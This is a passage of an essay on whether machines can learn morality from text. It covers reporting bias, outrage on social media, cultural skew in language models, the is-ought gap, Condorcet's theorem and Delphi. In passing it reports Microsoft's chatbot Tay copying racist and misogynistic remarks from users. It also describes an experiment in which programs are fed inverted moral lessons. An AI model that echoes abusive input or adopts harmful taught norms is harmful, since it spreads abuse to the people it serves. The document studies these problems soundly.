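The case that written experience can replace a body is strongest for prediction. Delphi agreed closely with people, and the models rated good and bad, without having bodies, and some of these systems had never processed an image. Sensory experience might still improve predictions about unusual injuries or sensations that people rarely describe, but it doesn't seem necessary for predictions about conduct that people often discuss.

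Tests of moral understanding have had mixed results. Hills defines such understanding by what someone can do, so researchers can test a machine for it without first settling whether the machine feels anything. Delphi usually changed its answer in the right direction when a detail changed, which is one of the abilities she lists. But several models did worse than people in Kilov and colleagues' harder test of picking out the relevant facts, which is part of being able to explain a verdict. Newer models may well do better. Someone who thinks only those who have been hurt can understand the explanation "because it hurts" will not accept any such test.

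There is little evidence that text alone can make a machine care. Lee and colleagues suggest that the Washington story worked partly because young children want to please adults, so the father's approval in the story appealed to a wish they already had. A machine has no such wish unless someone builds or trains one into it. Quixote avoided stealing because Harrison and colleagues turned stories into rewards. GPT-2's training text contained plenty of disapproval, but the model still needed a filter to stop it from writing obscenities.

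For many purposes it may not matter whether a machine cares, as long as its verdicts reliably control what it does. Rzepka and Araki's program can follow its two-thirds rule without caring about anyone, but nothing stops it from acting on a wrong verdict. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn has learned from everyone around him that helping a slave to escape is stealing. He believes it and feels guilty, but he likes Jim, who is escaping, too much to turn him in. A program that had learned the same norm from the same people, but had no sympathy, would have turned Jim in. Sympathy isn't always a good guide either, since film audiences also feel it for charming bank robbers.

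## Does the written record show how people act and feel?

A program that learns only from text depends on what people choose to write down. Even if written accounts of experience can substitute for having a body, they may be a poor sample of what people experience.

### Murder and breathing

People breathe all the time and hardly ever commit murder, but they write more about murder than about breathing. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) looked up words in Google's counts for about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. "Was late" occurred 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. Gordon and Van Durme use the term "reporting bias" for this mismatch between the world and what people write about it. It arises because writers leave out what their readers already know and include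 what they expect to be interesting.

Crashes show how large the bias can get. The first two columns of figures come from Gordon and Van Durme, and dividing one by the other gives the third:

| Vehicle | Crashes in the United States, 2006 | Mentions in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

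The last column is only a rough guide, since people also write about crashes in other countries and other years.

The same bias can make a mostly harmless act look bad. Suppose, using invented numbers, that children climb trees 100,000 times and break an arm 100 times. If parents describe half of the broken arms and one in 5,000 of the uneventful climbs in their blogs, they will produce 50 accounts of pain and fear and 20 cheerful ones. A program that finds all 70 accounts will classify climbing trees as bad under the Hokkaido group's two-thirds rule, because 71% of the accounts are unhappy, although 99.9% of the climbs ended well. With a hundred times as many blogs, the program would find 7,000 accounts, and 71% would still be unhappy.

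In general, let *a* be the share of occasions that end badly, and let *b* and *g* be the chances that someone writes about a bad occasion and a good one:

share of unhappy accounts = *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)*g*)

To calculate *a* from the accounts, the program needs a figure they don't contain, which is how much more likely people are to write about a bad occasion (here, 2,500 times).

Reporting bias probably makes descriptive norms harder to learn than injunctive ones. A program that judged what is usual by counting words, as Rzepka and Araki planned in 2005, might conclude that murder is more normal than breathing. But nearly three million mentions of murder would help it judge whether people disapprove of murder. That judgment goes wrong when people write about an act mainly because of how it turned out, as with the trees.

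Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for what writers take for granted. Someone who writes that they dropped a glass but it didn't break evidently expects dropped glasses to break, and "he pushed in front of everyone, but nobody minded" implies that people usually mind. Gordon and Schubert used simple textual patterns to learn how often ordinary events happen, and checked the results for accuracy. In a later, less encouraging test, *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested five language models on choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event, then added "but surprisingly" sentences to the evidence. Accuracy fell for four of the five, often because the models handled negation badly.

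### Do larger models make up for it?

Shwartz and Choi also used BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 to repeat the comparison of murder and breathing. The models had learned some facts that people rarely state, but they exaggerated the frequency of rare events such as dying even more than the web text did. When the prompt was about a man who had received a parking ticket, some of GPT-2's continuations had him arrested, so a program that looked for consequences in such text would overestimate how serious a parking violation is.

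Those models were small. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked larger ones for the typical colours of objects. This is a good test because "green banana" is much more common in Google Books than "yellow banana". For objects with one typical colour, counting phrases in books gave the right answer 44% of the time. Given five examples, the smallest version of GPT-3 was right 20% of the time and the largest 82%. So a large enough model can learn that bananas are yellow from text that mentions green ones more often. Liu and colleagues warn against generalising from colours to other kinds of knowledge.

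Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, give a reason for the warning. They studied models that learn from captioned images. People who write captions rarely mention positions, exact numbers, what happened before or after, or what is absent. For example, a caption for a picture of a cat and a dog would not usually say that there are no parrots. The models did poorly on all four, and using more data, larger models or captions translated from other languages did not fix this. Training on captions from people instructed to include such details helped.

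Accounts of conduct probably have the same gap, because people rarely bother to write that nobody got hurt or that nobody objected. The remedy with the best evidence is to ask people for what they normally leave out. ATOMIC and Delphi's training data were collected in a similar way, by asking crowdworkers about everyday events. But much of the appeal of blogs and novels is that they already exist, whereas these answers have to be collected.

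### Outrage that earns likes

People may also express stronger feelings than they have. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets, and ran two experiments with 240 participants in total. They found that people learn to express more outrage over time, both from the likes and shares they get and from what other users do, so the anger in a tweet is partly evidence about its audience. According to the British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, people in politically moderate networks are particularly sensitive to likes and shares.

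Readers then overestimate the anger. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, asked Twitter users in real time how outraged they were, and asked observers to judge the users' outrage from their messages. The observers inferred more outrage than the users reported, especially if they spent more time on social media learning about politics. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage made people overestimate the whole group's outrage too. A program trained on readers' ratings of how angry posts are will presumably overestimate outrage too.

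How much the exaggeration matters depends on which acts it affects. Suppose, as before, that anger appears in 30% of accounts of condemned acts and 10% of accounts of other acts, so that one angry account triples the odds of condemnation. If the hope of likes doubles both figures, to 60% and 20%, an angry account still triples the odds. If it instead adds 30 percentage points to each, giving 60% and 40%, an angry account multiplies the odds by only 1.5. So exaggeration does the most harm where people earn likes for being angry about things that few of them condemn in private.

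Twitter may be worse in this respect than the blogs the Hokkaido group used. Rzepka and Araki point out that Japanese bloggers are usually anonymous and seem to state their opinions openly. But anonymous bloggers can still enjoy their readers' approval.

Researchers can measure the gap between what people feel and what they express in a post by asking them what they felt, as in the 2023 study. People may understate their anger to a researcher, however. A program could use such answers to learn how much to discount angry posts.

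### Sarcasm and dragons

The sentence "Wonderful, my flatmate has stolen my money again" contains a cheerful word but expresses displeasure. Rzepka and Araki list irony, along with negation and complex expressions, among the things that programs that classify opinions process badly. They treat irony as a problem that better language tools will solve.

Better tools will detect a flatmate's sarcasm about a theft, but to do so they rely on the knowledge that theft is unwelcome, which is what the program was supposed to learn. This doesn't matter for theft, because the program can learn from the many people who complain about it sincerely. The problem is more serious when the norm is unfamiliar and a program can't easily determine whether "how generous of him to bring a gift" is praise or mockery.

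Fiction raises a similar worry. Rzepka and Araki admit that the web is full of fictional worlds, and that a program shouldn't conclude from Harry Potter that people can fly on broomsticks. But they argue that people who invent worlds still put human emotions into them and describe punishments for evil deeds, and that readers feel for aliens and dragons too.

This is a good reply about approval. If a dragon burns down a village in a story, the villagers' anger is decent evidence that the author and readers object to burning villages. But fiction is less reliable about an act's real consequences. A crime novelist can send every murderer to prison, so a program that learned from crime novels would correctly learn that people condemn murder but overestimate how often the police solve murders.

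Reviews of shooting games are harder to defend, because the reviewers' joy may be real. Separating fiction from fact before counting would help, but Rzepka and Araki's 2015 experiments don't test how well a program could do this.

### Which people do the writing?

The Hokkaido programs learned from Japanese bloggers. Most language models learn from a much larger part of the web, but that part is also uneven. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that 42.08% of a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, was in English and 6.48% was in Russian, the next most common language.

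In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave one of OpenAI's GPT models the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as family, religion and trust, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and least like those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across 49 countries, the further a country's culture was from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's (a correlation of −0.70).

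The model also resembled people more in countries where more people use the internet, with a correlation of 0.69. This fits the explanation that the training text lacks writing by people who can't get online. But those countries also tend to be richer and more developed, and companies adjust their models after the initial training, so the missing writing may not be the whole cause.

A model that answers like an American might still correctly predict how people in other societies would answer. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested this with GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios, and asked each model how acceptable people in each of 90 societies would find them. They compared the models' answers with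 those from a survey of 25,422 people.

All four models made societies look too similar. The differences they estimated were on average 43% to 49% as large as those in the survey. They also did poorly at identifying which societies were stricter about a given scenario, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) used moral questionnaires and also concluded that language models fail to represent the moral frameworks of different cultures.

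The models distinguished societies best on kissing and flirting, and poorly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences that involve vulgarity. They call this explanation provisional because they tested only 15 behaviours. If it is right, this is reporting bias again, since travellers warn each other about kissing in public but hardly anyone writes about where it is rude to read a newspaper.

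When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings were very close to the ones they gave for the United States. They weren't especially close to Americans' survey answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th closest among the 90 societies. The models were defaulting to an estimate of American views that wasn't very accurate.

The survey's samples also weren't nationally representative, and about 70% of the participants in an average society were students. But when Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about university students and compared its estimates with students' answers, the correlation was 0.30, hardly better than the 0.28 for the general question.

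### Victims who don't write

Comparing countries doesn't show whose accounts are missing within each one. A man who swindles a pensioner may boast about it online, while the pensioner may be too ashamed to tell her family. Someone killed in an attack can't write about it. So the more an act silences its victim, the less a program will find about the victim's suffering. Relatives, witnesses and journalists make up for this in most murders, but some victims have no one to write for them.

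Young children appear mostly in their parents' accounts. Animals can't write, though some pet owners blog about how their pets react. The emotion words that Komuda and colleagues found for "eating beef" all came from people, not cattle.

Earlier generations left plenty of text, but only some people could write. Several American slave states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read or write. A program that learned from the books and letters of that time would learn far more about how slaveholders felt than about how enslaved people felt.

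Surveys can fill part of this gap. Interviewers for the World Values Survey mostly visit people at home, so they can include someone who has never posted anything. But they interview only adults. For infants, animals and the dead, researchers have to rely on other evidence, such as how a creature behaves when it is hurt. Someone then has to decide how much weight to give that evidence relative to the written accounts.

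### Asking in other languages

Rzepka and Araki hoped that comparing several languages would act as a safeguard, because a prejudice common among Japanese bloggers might stand out beside what people write in other languages. In *First Trials with Culture-Dependent Moral Commonsense Acquisition* (2018), they began extending their program to English and Chinese. They call these tests preliminary and end by inviting discussion of which values, such as tolerance, a machine with human-level intelligence should adopt.

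Researchers have since used language models to test the idea on a larger scale, with modest results. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) applied Schramowski and colleagues' moral direction to German, Czech, Arabic, Chinese and English. The models encoded different moral biases, but these didn't necessarily match the differences between people's opinions.

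Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their test in the local survey languages of 16 societies. The average correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, but all four models still underestimated how much societies differ. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, but none of the models reproduced the difference in either English or Arabic. This would be expected if a model learns what Arabic speakers write but not which country each writer lives in.

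Even a perfect comparison between languages would not settle what to do when they disagree. Rzepka and Araki's example is Osama bin Laden, whom some groups considered a hero and others wanted dead. A program that averages the two opinions gets "ambiguous", which is neither side's view.

### False accounts and trusted sources

Some people write to mislead. A company, a government or a group of pranksters could publish many false accounts to make an act look more popular or more hated than it is. A program that counts accounts is vulnerable to this because one person can write many. Rzepka and Araki were aware of malicious users and mass delusions. In 2014 they planned "credibility modules" that would compare the crowd's opinions with trustworthy sources such as highly cited research papers, and in 2015 they planned a "doubt mechanism" that would also consult legal documents and blogs in other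 languages. They had built neither by then, so their results don't show whether such checks would work. Their 2015 program ignored exact repetitions, but that wouldn't stop someone who reworded the same claim on several blogs.

Research papers could correct a common mistake about facts, such as whether a medicine is dangerous. They are less help in deciding whether to break a promise to a friend. They also have their own reporting bias. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that a model trained mostly on published successes gets a distorted picture of science, in which most experiments succeed.

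The law is a useful check on serious wrongs, but most lies and nearly all rudeness are legal. Human rights may be more useful, because they can show when a popular verdict treats some group unfairly. *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, by Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, examined whether five language models' answers to the World Values Survey conflicted with human rights principles. Jiang and colleagues had already checked Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. These checks can find bad answers, but they don't correct the text that the answers came from.

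Surveying people directly avoids many of the problems with text, and researchers have tried using survey answers to correct language models. Extra training on surveys from dozens of countries improved a model's predictions across those countries but made it less accurate about English moral norms.

Surveys also cover few acts. Eriksson and colleagues surveyed more than 25,000 people to cover 150 scenarios, whereas the public asked Delphi millions of questions. A sensible compromise is to survey people about some acts, measure the errors in the text-based verdicts on them, and use those errors to correct the verdicts on the rest. The models' errors varied widely between behaviours, though, so a correction that works for kissing might not work for reading a newspaper.

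## Does what people condemn show what is wrong?

Even a complete and honest record would leave a problem. Imagine that everyone involved in every event, victims included, wrote down exactly what they felt, and that a program could read it all. It might then reason about the money in the flatmate's drawer like this:

1. Most people condemn stealing money.
2. Therefore, stealing money is wrong.

Both statements are true, but the second doesn't follow from the first. In a 1958 Gallup poll, only 4% of Americans approved of marriages between black and white people. The same reasoning would have supported the conclusion that these marriages were wrong. By 2021, 94% approved, so it would no longer have supported that conclusion, although nothing about the marriages had changed.

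The argument needs another premise, such as "whatever most people condemn is wrong". This could mean that the majority's condemnation makes an act wrong, so the majority can't be mistaken. Or it could mean that the majority usually recognises which acts are wrong but can be mistaken. The crowd assumption behind the Hokkaido programs is closer to the second reading, since Rzepka and Araki assume that most people express ethically correct opinions about the behaviour of others.

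### From "is" to "ought"

In the *Treatise*, Hume complained that writers on morality begin with statements about God or human affairs, which they connect with "is" and "is not", and then switch to "ought" and "ought not" without telling the reader. He argued that "ought" expresses something new, so the writer should explain how it can follow from statements that are "entirely different from it". Scholars disagree about whether he thought this was impossible to explain or only that nobody had explained it.

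The Hokkaido programs make the switch by returning the verdict "bad" when two-thirds of the words are negative. The words came from blogs, but a programmer chose what to call the verdict.

We can't avoid the problem by defining "wrong" as "condemned by most people", because the two expressions don't mean the same thing. G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains a test for such definitions, known as the open question argument. Nobody who understands English needs to ask whether a bachelor is unmarried, but in 1958 it made sense to ask, "Most people condemn these marriages, but are they wrong?"

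Moore's test can show that two terms differ in meaning, but they may still refer to the same thing. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was. Wrongness might similarly turn out to consist in condemnation, but anyone who thinks so has to argue for it, just as chemists had to do experiments to find out what water is.

As *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recounts, Moore also coined the term "naturalistic fallacy". Writers on AI now use it for almost any argument that goes from "is" to "ought" without a moral premise.

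### Copying what people value

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, find this fallacy in value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. They point out that "values" can mean either people's preferences or principles that someone can defend. Observing people reveals only their preferences, and the fact that people behave a certain way doesn't imply that anyone ought to. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from Twitter users, some of whom sent it racist and misogynistic remarks. Tay replied in kind, and Microsoft shut it down.

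The argument also applies to the Hokkaido programs. Unlike Tay, which copied conduct, they count reactions to conduct, so they might have learned that people hate remarks like Tay's. But an injunctive norm like this is still a fact about a group. Kim and colleagues treat "Many people find deception to be unethical" as a description, just like "The grass is green".

Someone could add the premise that machines ought to have our values, whatever those values are. Kim and colleagues accept that this would close the gap in the inference, but ask what justifies the premise. An earlier version of the argument, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019), rejects the premise outright because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery.

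Designers can keep bad behaviour out of the training data, but then they are relying on their own principles to decide what is wrong. The 2019 paper describes a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people instead. The paper also discusses the Moral Machine, a website that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Leaving race out of its scenarios was an ethical decision, and it made the results reflect people's preferences less accurately, since some people have racist preferences.

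### A watch and an ambulance

Kim and colleagues want principles to supply the "ought", with observation supplying only the facts. Their main example is a shoplifter who steals a watch because he would like one and can get away with it. According to their generalization principle, you must be able to believe, rationally, that your reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted as you do. In logical notation, a plan passes if

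◇ₐ P[∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)]

Here *a* is the shoplifter, C stands for his reasons and A for stealing. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". The theft is ethical only if he can rationally believe that everyone with his reasons could steal while he still wanted a watch and could still get away with taking one. He can't believe this, because shops would install security measures, so the theft is unethical.

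The formula comes from Kantian ethical theory. But how shops would respond is an empirical question, and Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners. An ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip fails the same test if other drivers would then ignore sirens.

They add two more principles, which require people to maximise utility and to respect each other's autonomy. Popular opinion can matter here as well, for example as evidence of what other drivers will do. Pulling out without waiting for a gap in the traffic is dangerous where drivers consider it unacceptable, because nobody expects it, but it may be fine where drivers make allowances for it.

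On this view, text mining would still be useful. Blogs could show that people start locking their drawers after a theft, though not that taking a flatmate's money is wrong.

Kim and colleagues don't try to defend their principles in the paper, so they give readers who reject those principles no reason to accept the verdicts. The generalization principle also seems to condemn some harmless plans. For example, someone might swim at six in the morning because the pool is empty then. If everyone who wants an empty pool did the same, the pool would be full. This plan fails for the same reason as the shoplifter's, but there is nothing wrong with swimming early.

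### A hundred and one judges

The crowd assumption doesn't say that condemnation makes an act wrong. It treats the majority as a good witness, and a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 seems to support it. Suppose 101 people judge independently whether an act is wrong, and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, which has the probability

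P = Σ C(101, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 51 to 101

C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 101. If *p*, each person's chance of being right, is 0.6, the majority is right about 98% of the time, so it is much more reliable than any one person. But if *p* is 0.4, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and adding more people makes it less reliable.

Written accounts alone don't show whether the people who wrote them tend to judge acts correctly. Suppose 61 of 101 bloggers condemn an act. The act is probably wrong if bloggers tend to be right about such acts and probably fine if they tend to be mistaken, but their posts would be the same in either case.

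Requiring a larger majority doesn't help. Under the Hokkaido group's two-thirds rule, at least 68 of the 101 people would have to agree. When *p* is 0.6, that many agree on the right answer about 8% of the time and almost never on the wrong one. When *p* is 0.4, these figures are reversed. The rule makes the program return "ambiguous" much more often, but when *p* is 0.4, a clear verdict is still almost certain to be wrong.

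To estimate *p*, someone has to check some of the crowd's answers by other means. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the real weight, which the organisers could check by weighing the ox. Talat and colleagues consider it a category error to treat morality the same way, because moral questions have no single answer that anyone can verify. If they mean that there are no right answers, Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply, since *p* has no meaning. If they mean that there are right answers but we can't check them, the theorem applies, but we can't use it because we can't estimate *p*.

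Checking the crowd on easy cases may not show whether *p* is high on other questions, because *p* can differ from one question to another. Most people are right about murder and theft, but plenty of people who were right about theft were wrong about slavery.

Bloggers aren't independent either. They read the same news, repeat each other's opinions and often grew up with the same religion. Suppose 99 bloggers get their opinions from nine columnists, with 11 bloggers following each. If each columnist is independently right with probability 0.6, the majority of the bloggers is right only about 73% of the time, the same as the majority of the columnists. Rzepka and Araki are aware of this danger and cite James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds* on groups that do no better than individuals because their members work together or follow someone charismatic.

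They do think that people usually judge others correctly, even when they explain their judgements badly. We plausibly judge a stranger's theft more fairly than our own, since we have nothing to gain by excusing it. But people also favour their own group when they judge others, which Kim and colleagues list as a common bias in ethical decisions.

Asking professional philosophers instead of bloggers may not raise *p* by much. Kim and colleagues cite research in which ethicists' intuitions were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as anyone else's. The 2019 paper adds that we would need valid principles to test whether experts are reliable, and if we had those principles, we could use them instead of asking the experts.

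### What Huck feels

In "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discusses the conflict between Huck's sympathy for Jim and his guilt about helping him escape from slavery. Huck can't think of a principle to support his sympathy, so he concludes that he is weak and wicked, not that slavery is wrong.

If Huck had written a blog about helping Jim escape, anyone mining it for moral norms would have to decide which of his feelings to count. Guilt is one of the better signs that someone has broken a norm, so a program based on the best available psychology would count his guilt and classify helping Jim as wrong. That would correctly describe the norms Huck grew up with.

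The feelings that follow an act are even more misleading here about whether it was wrong. Later in the novel, Huck writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, and feels washed clean of sin for the first time in his life. Then he remembers how kind Jim has been, tears up the letter and decides that he will go to hell.

A program that counted sympathy and ignored guilt would correctly approve of Huck helping Jim. But it might also condemn a nurse for vaccinating a crying child. Bennett thinks we should check our principles against our sympathies, though he doesn't think sympathy should always win. He contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who in Bennett's reading felt some sympathy for his victims but overrode it for the sake of an appalling morality. To prefer Huck's sympathy to his guilt, we need some prior idea that slavery is wrong, which is what the program was supposed to learn.

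Even a complete record of everyone's feelings, including those of enslaved people, wouldn't solve the problem. In Missouri, where Huck comes from, enslaved people were less than a fifth of the population, while in South Carolina and Mississippi, by 1860, they were more than half. A program that polled each state separately could therefore have classified slavery as wrong in Mississippi and acceptable in Missouri, although it was surely wrong in both.

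### When the majority changes its mind

In "Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster" (2021), Ben Kenward and Thomas Sinclair argue that machines built on the current moral consensus could reinforce that consensus and slow moral progress. They are especially worried about the environment, where they think present norms demand far too little of us. But they see a similar risk in building more progressive norms into machines, because those norms could also become fixed.

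A program with a two-thirds rule could have this effect even if it measured opinion perfectly. Suppose 70% of people accept some practice and 30% condemn it. Someone who asks ten neighbours about it will probably hear a few objections, but the program will answer "good" every time. If many people ask the program and some adopt its verdict, the next survey may well find fewer than 30% opposed.

The program would change its verdict once enough people had changed theirs, but someone has to disagree with the prevailing view first, and a program of this kind only reproduces that view. Talat and colleagues cite the abolition of slavery and the growing acceptance of gay people as examples of societies revising their ethics through dissent. They expect future generations to look back on some of our views as we look back on those of the past.

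### The dispute over Delphi

Talat and colleagues made these arguments against Delphi, which was trained on crowdworkers' judgements. Its designers call it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it predicts people's judgements and doesn't prescribe what is right. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that answers "it's wrong" tells people what they ought to do, whatever its designers intended.

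They also think this undermines the designers' claim to have collected diverse judgements. Conflicting answers are useful in a survey, but they make a guide to conduct contradict itself. Averaging removes the contradictions, but then the majority view is treated as correct. Prejudice against Roma people, which most people share in some parts of Europe, would be treated as a moral truth.

They also object that nobody answers for Delphi's verdicts. Crowdworkers can defend or change their judgements, but they can't control what Delphi does with them. Someone who disagrees with Delphi has nobody to argue with. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority without letting anyone take part. They would prefer machines that are safe the way seat belts are, without making moral judgements.

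*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) interprets critics as arguing that machines can't learn morality because it is too complex and open-ended. The critics don't need a claim that strong. Even if machines can learn morality, an average of people's opinions may not be the right thing for them to learn.

Jiang and colleagues maintain in their revised paper that Delphi is descriptive, and they present it as a first step. In response to the point about seat belts, they note that AI systems already make decisions with moral implications when they screen job applicants or drive cars, whether or not anyone designed them to consider those implications. Regulation and human supervision help, but Jiang and colleagues think neither can keep up with the speed and scale of such systems.

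The descriptive reply is fair if people treat Delphi's answers as predictions, and its website did carry the warning "Model outputs should not be used for advice for humans". The wording of the answers could have made this clearer. "Most American crowdworkers would call this wrong", for example, is plainly a prediction and specifies whose opinion is being predicted. But the reply doesn't cover uses in which Delphi's verdict controls another system, such as an agent in a game. Someone then has to explain why the crowdworkers' opinion should decide what that system does.

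Jiang and colleagues base their theory on Rawls's "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951), which they describe as crowdsourcing the moral opinions of a wide variety of people. But Rawls wanted only the opinions of competent judges, who are reasonable, well informed about the world and able to sympathise with interests they don't share. He counted a judgement only if the judge had examined the facts carefully, had nothing to gain or lose, and felt certain of it. He then looked for principles that would yield the same judgements.

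Delphi's crowdworkers didn't have to meet these conditions, and most of them judged a phrase or a sentence with no facts to examine. The blogs are even further from Rawls's procedure. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he sets aside judgements people make when they are upset or frightened. The flatmate wrote his post while furious about losing his own money, so Rawls would have excluded his reaction, which is the kind an emotion lexicon is designed to find.

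### Lessons from an inverted world

Taylor Olson and Kenneth Forbus, of Northwestern University, build programs that learn norms from what people tell them, but they don't think this is enough for morality. For each behaviour, their program in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2021) separately records an injunctive norm, which is how people evaluate the behaviour (obligatory, optional or impermissible), and a descriptive norm, which is how common it is. From "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal", it learns that stealing is impermissible and that it happens sometimes.

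The program counts each statement as 90% support for its claim and leaves the other 10% uncommitted. It combines statements using a formula called Dempster's rule. When *n* people say the same thing and nobody contradicts them, the uncommitted share falls to 0.1ⁿ, so if three people say that you mustn't eat on the bus, that claim gets 99.9% support. When people disagree, their claims split the support. In one example, two people say that you may eat on the bus, two say that you mustn't and one says that you should. "Optional" and "impermissible" each end up with about 47%. Like Condorcet's theorem, the formula assumes that the sources are independent, but the three people who agree might have read the same sign.

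The program answered all 94 test questions correctly, but the questions tested only whether it had learned what its teachers said. Olson and Forbus admit that the program can't criticise a norm. They write that "That's just not what we do here" is a weak reason for thinking it wrong to harm people. They think moral norms need support from something more than observation, but leave open whether this is reason, emotion or something else.

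Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, gave a program five moral axioms that no teacher can overrule. Four forbid harming others, treating them unfairly, hindering their freedom and hindering their access to resources. The fifth is a duty to help. If someone tells the program that kicking dogs is good, it checks its stored knowledge of kicking and dogs. Kicking a dog harms an agent, which an axiom forbids, so the program rejects the lesson. If no axiom applies, it accepts what its teachers say.

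To test this, Olson and Forbus took examples of bad behaviour from studies of moral development and reversed all the lessons. In this "Inverted World", teachers tell the program that it is obligatory to hit people and to eat with your fingers. The program should reject the lesson about hitting but accept the one about fingers, since table manners are a matter of convention. They compared it with a program that had no axioms:

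| Type of norm | Correct with axioms | Correct without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral prohibitions | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Moral obligations | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Conventions | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The program got one convention wrong, classifying talking back to a teacher as harm. It also did badly on obligations, because a duty to help doesn't make every way of helping obligatory, whereas a rule against harming forbids every way of harming. The program therefore couldn't work out that people should share.

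The test was rather favourable to the axioms because, where the original studies disagreed about whether an example was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus chose the label that fitted their principles. The zeros were also inevitable, since a program without axioms accepts whatever it is taught. Still, the experiment shows that a program can reject bad moral lessons and still learn manners. In a separate paper, Olson describes the question behind such tests as "what if the data said otherwise?" In that case, the Hokkaido programs would change their judgments to match the data.

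How well the axioms work depends on the facts the program has. An axiom against hindering people's freedom would protect Jim only if the program classified him as an agent. If it had learned both its facts and its norms from slaveholders, it might have classified him as property, and the axiom about access to resources would then have protected his owner.

### A warning device

Rzepka and Araki called their 2005 proposal a "safety valve". If the method only tells a robot when to stop and ask, it needs a much weaker premise than "whatever most people condemn is wrong". It is enough that condemned acts are wrong often enough to be worth a question. If *q* is the share of condemned acts that are really wrong, the robot should ask whenever

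*q* × (harm if the act is wrong) > cost of asking

Even if only one condemned act in five is wrong, asking a person makes sense when the possible harm is more than five times as bad as the interruption. This premise still contains an "ought", but most people would accept it. Asking also answers the complaint about accountability, because a person makes the decision and others can argue with that person.

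The device doesn't answer the objection that the majority can be wrong. In Huck's Missouri, it would have warned against helping Jim escape but not against sending him back. A robot that stopped at the warning and asked a neighbour would have got the same bad advice. So a warning can be a reason to stop, but the lack of one doesn't mean that an act is permissible.

Rzepka and Araki also defend their approach by asking whether it wouldn't be safer for machines to imitate "millions not few". Anyone who proposes principles instead has to answer this question. Two researchers chose the five axioms above, for example, and another two might have chosen worse ones. But even if imitating millions of people is safer than relying on a few programmers, that doesn't show that the millions are right.

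By 2014, they were also suggesting that machines could become better and more universal judges than people. That is a much more ambitious role than a warning device, because a judge has to be right, not just cautious.

### Supplying the missing premise

Some moral relativists would accept the stronger premise, because they hold that an act is wrong in a society if that society condemns it. If they are right, a program that measured condemnation accurately would also measure wrongness, and an "ought" could be derived from an "is". Moore's open-question argument wouldn't refute this view, since relativists can present the view as a discovery about wrongness rather than a definition of it. They also don't need Condorcet's jury theorem to show that the majority is likely to be right, because on their view the majority can't be mistaken about what is wrong in its own society.

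A serious problem for relativism is that it makes an abolitionist in a society that accepted slavery wrong by definition until the majority agreed. We could call the later change in opinion progress only by the standards of those who had already changed their minds. Relativists also have to say which society counts. Huck belonged to Missouri, to the United States and to the pair on the raft, which included Jim, who strongly favoured the escape.

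A relativist can still criticize a society's practices if they violate its deeper commitments. Americans who kept slaves also said that all men are created equal, so an abolitionist could accuse them of betraying their own principles. But a program would have to compare a society's principles with its practices to find such contradictions, because counting reactions to separate acts wouldn't reveal them.

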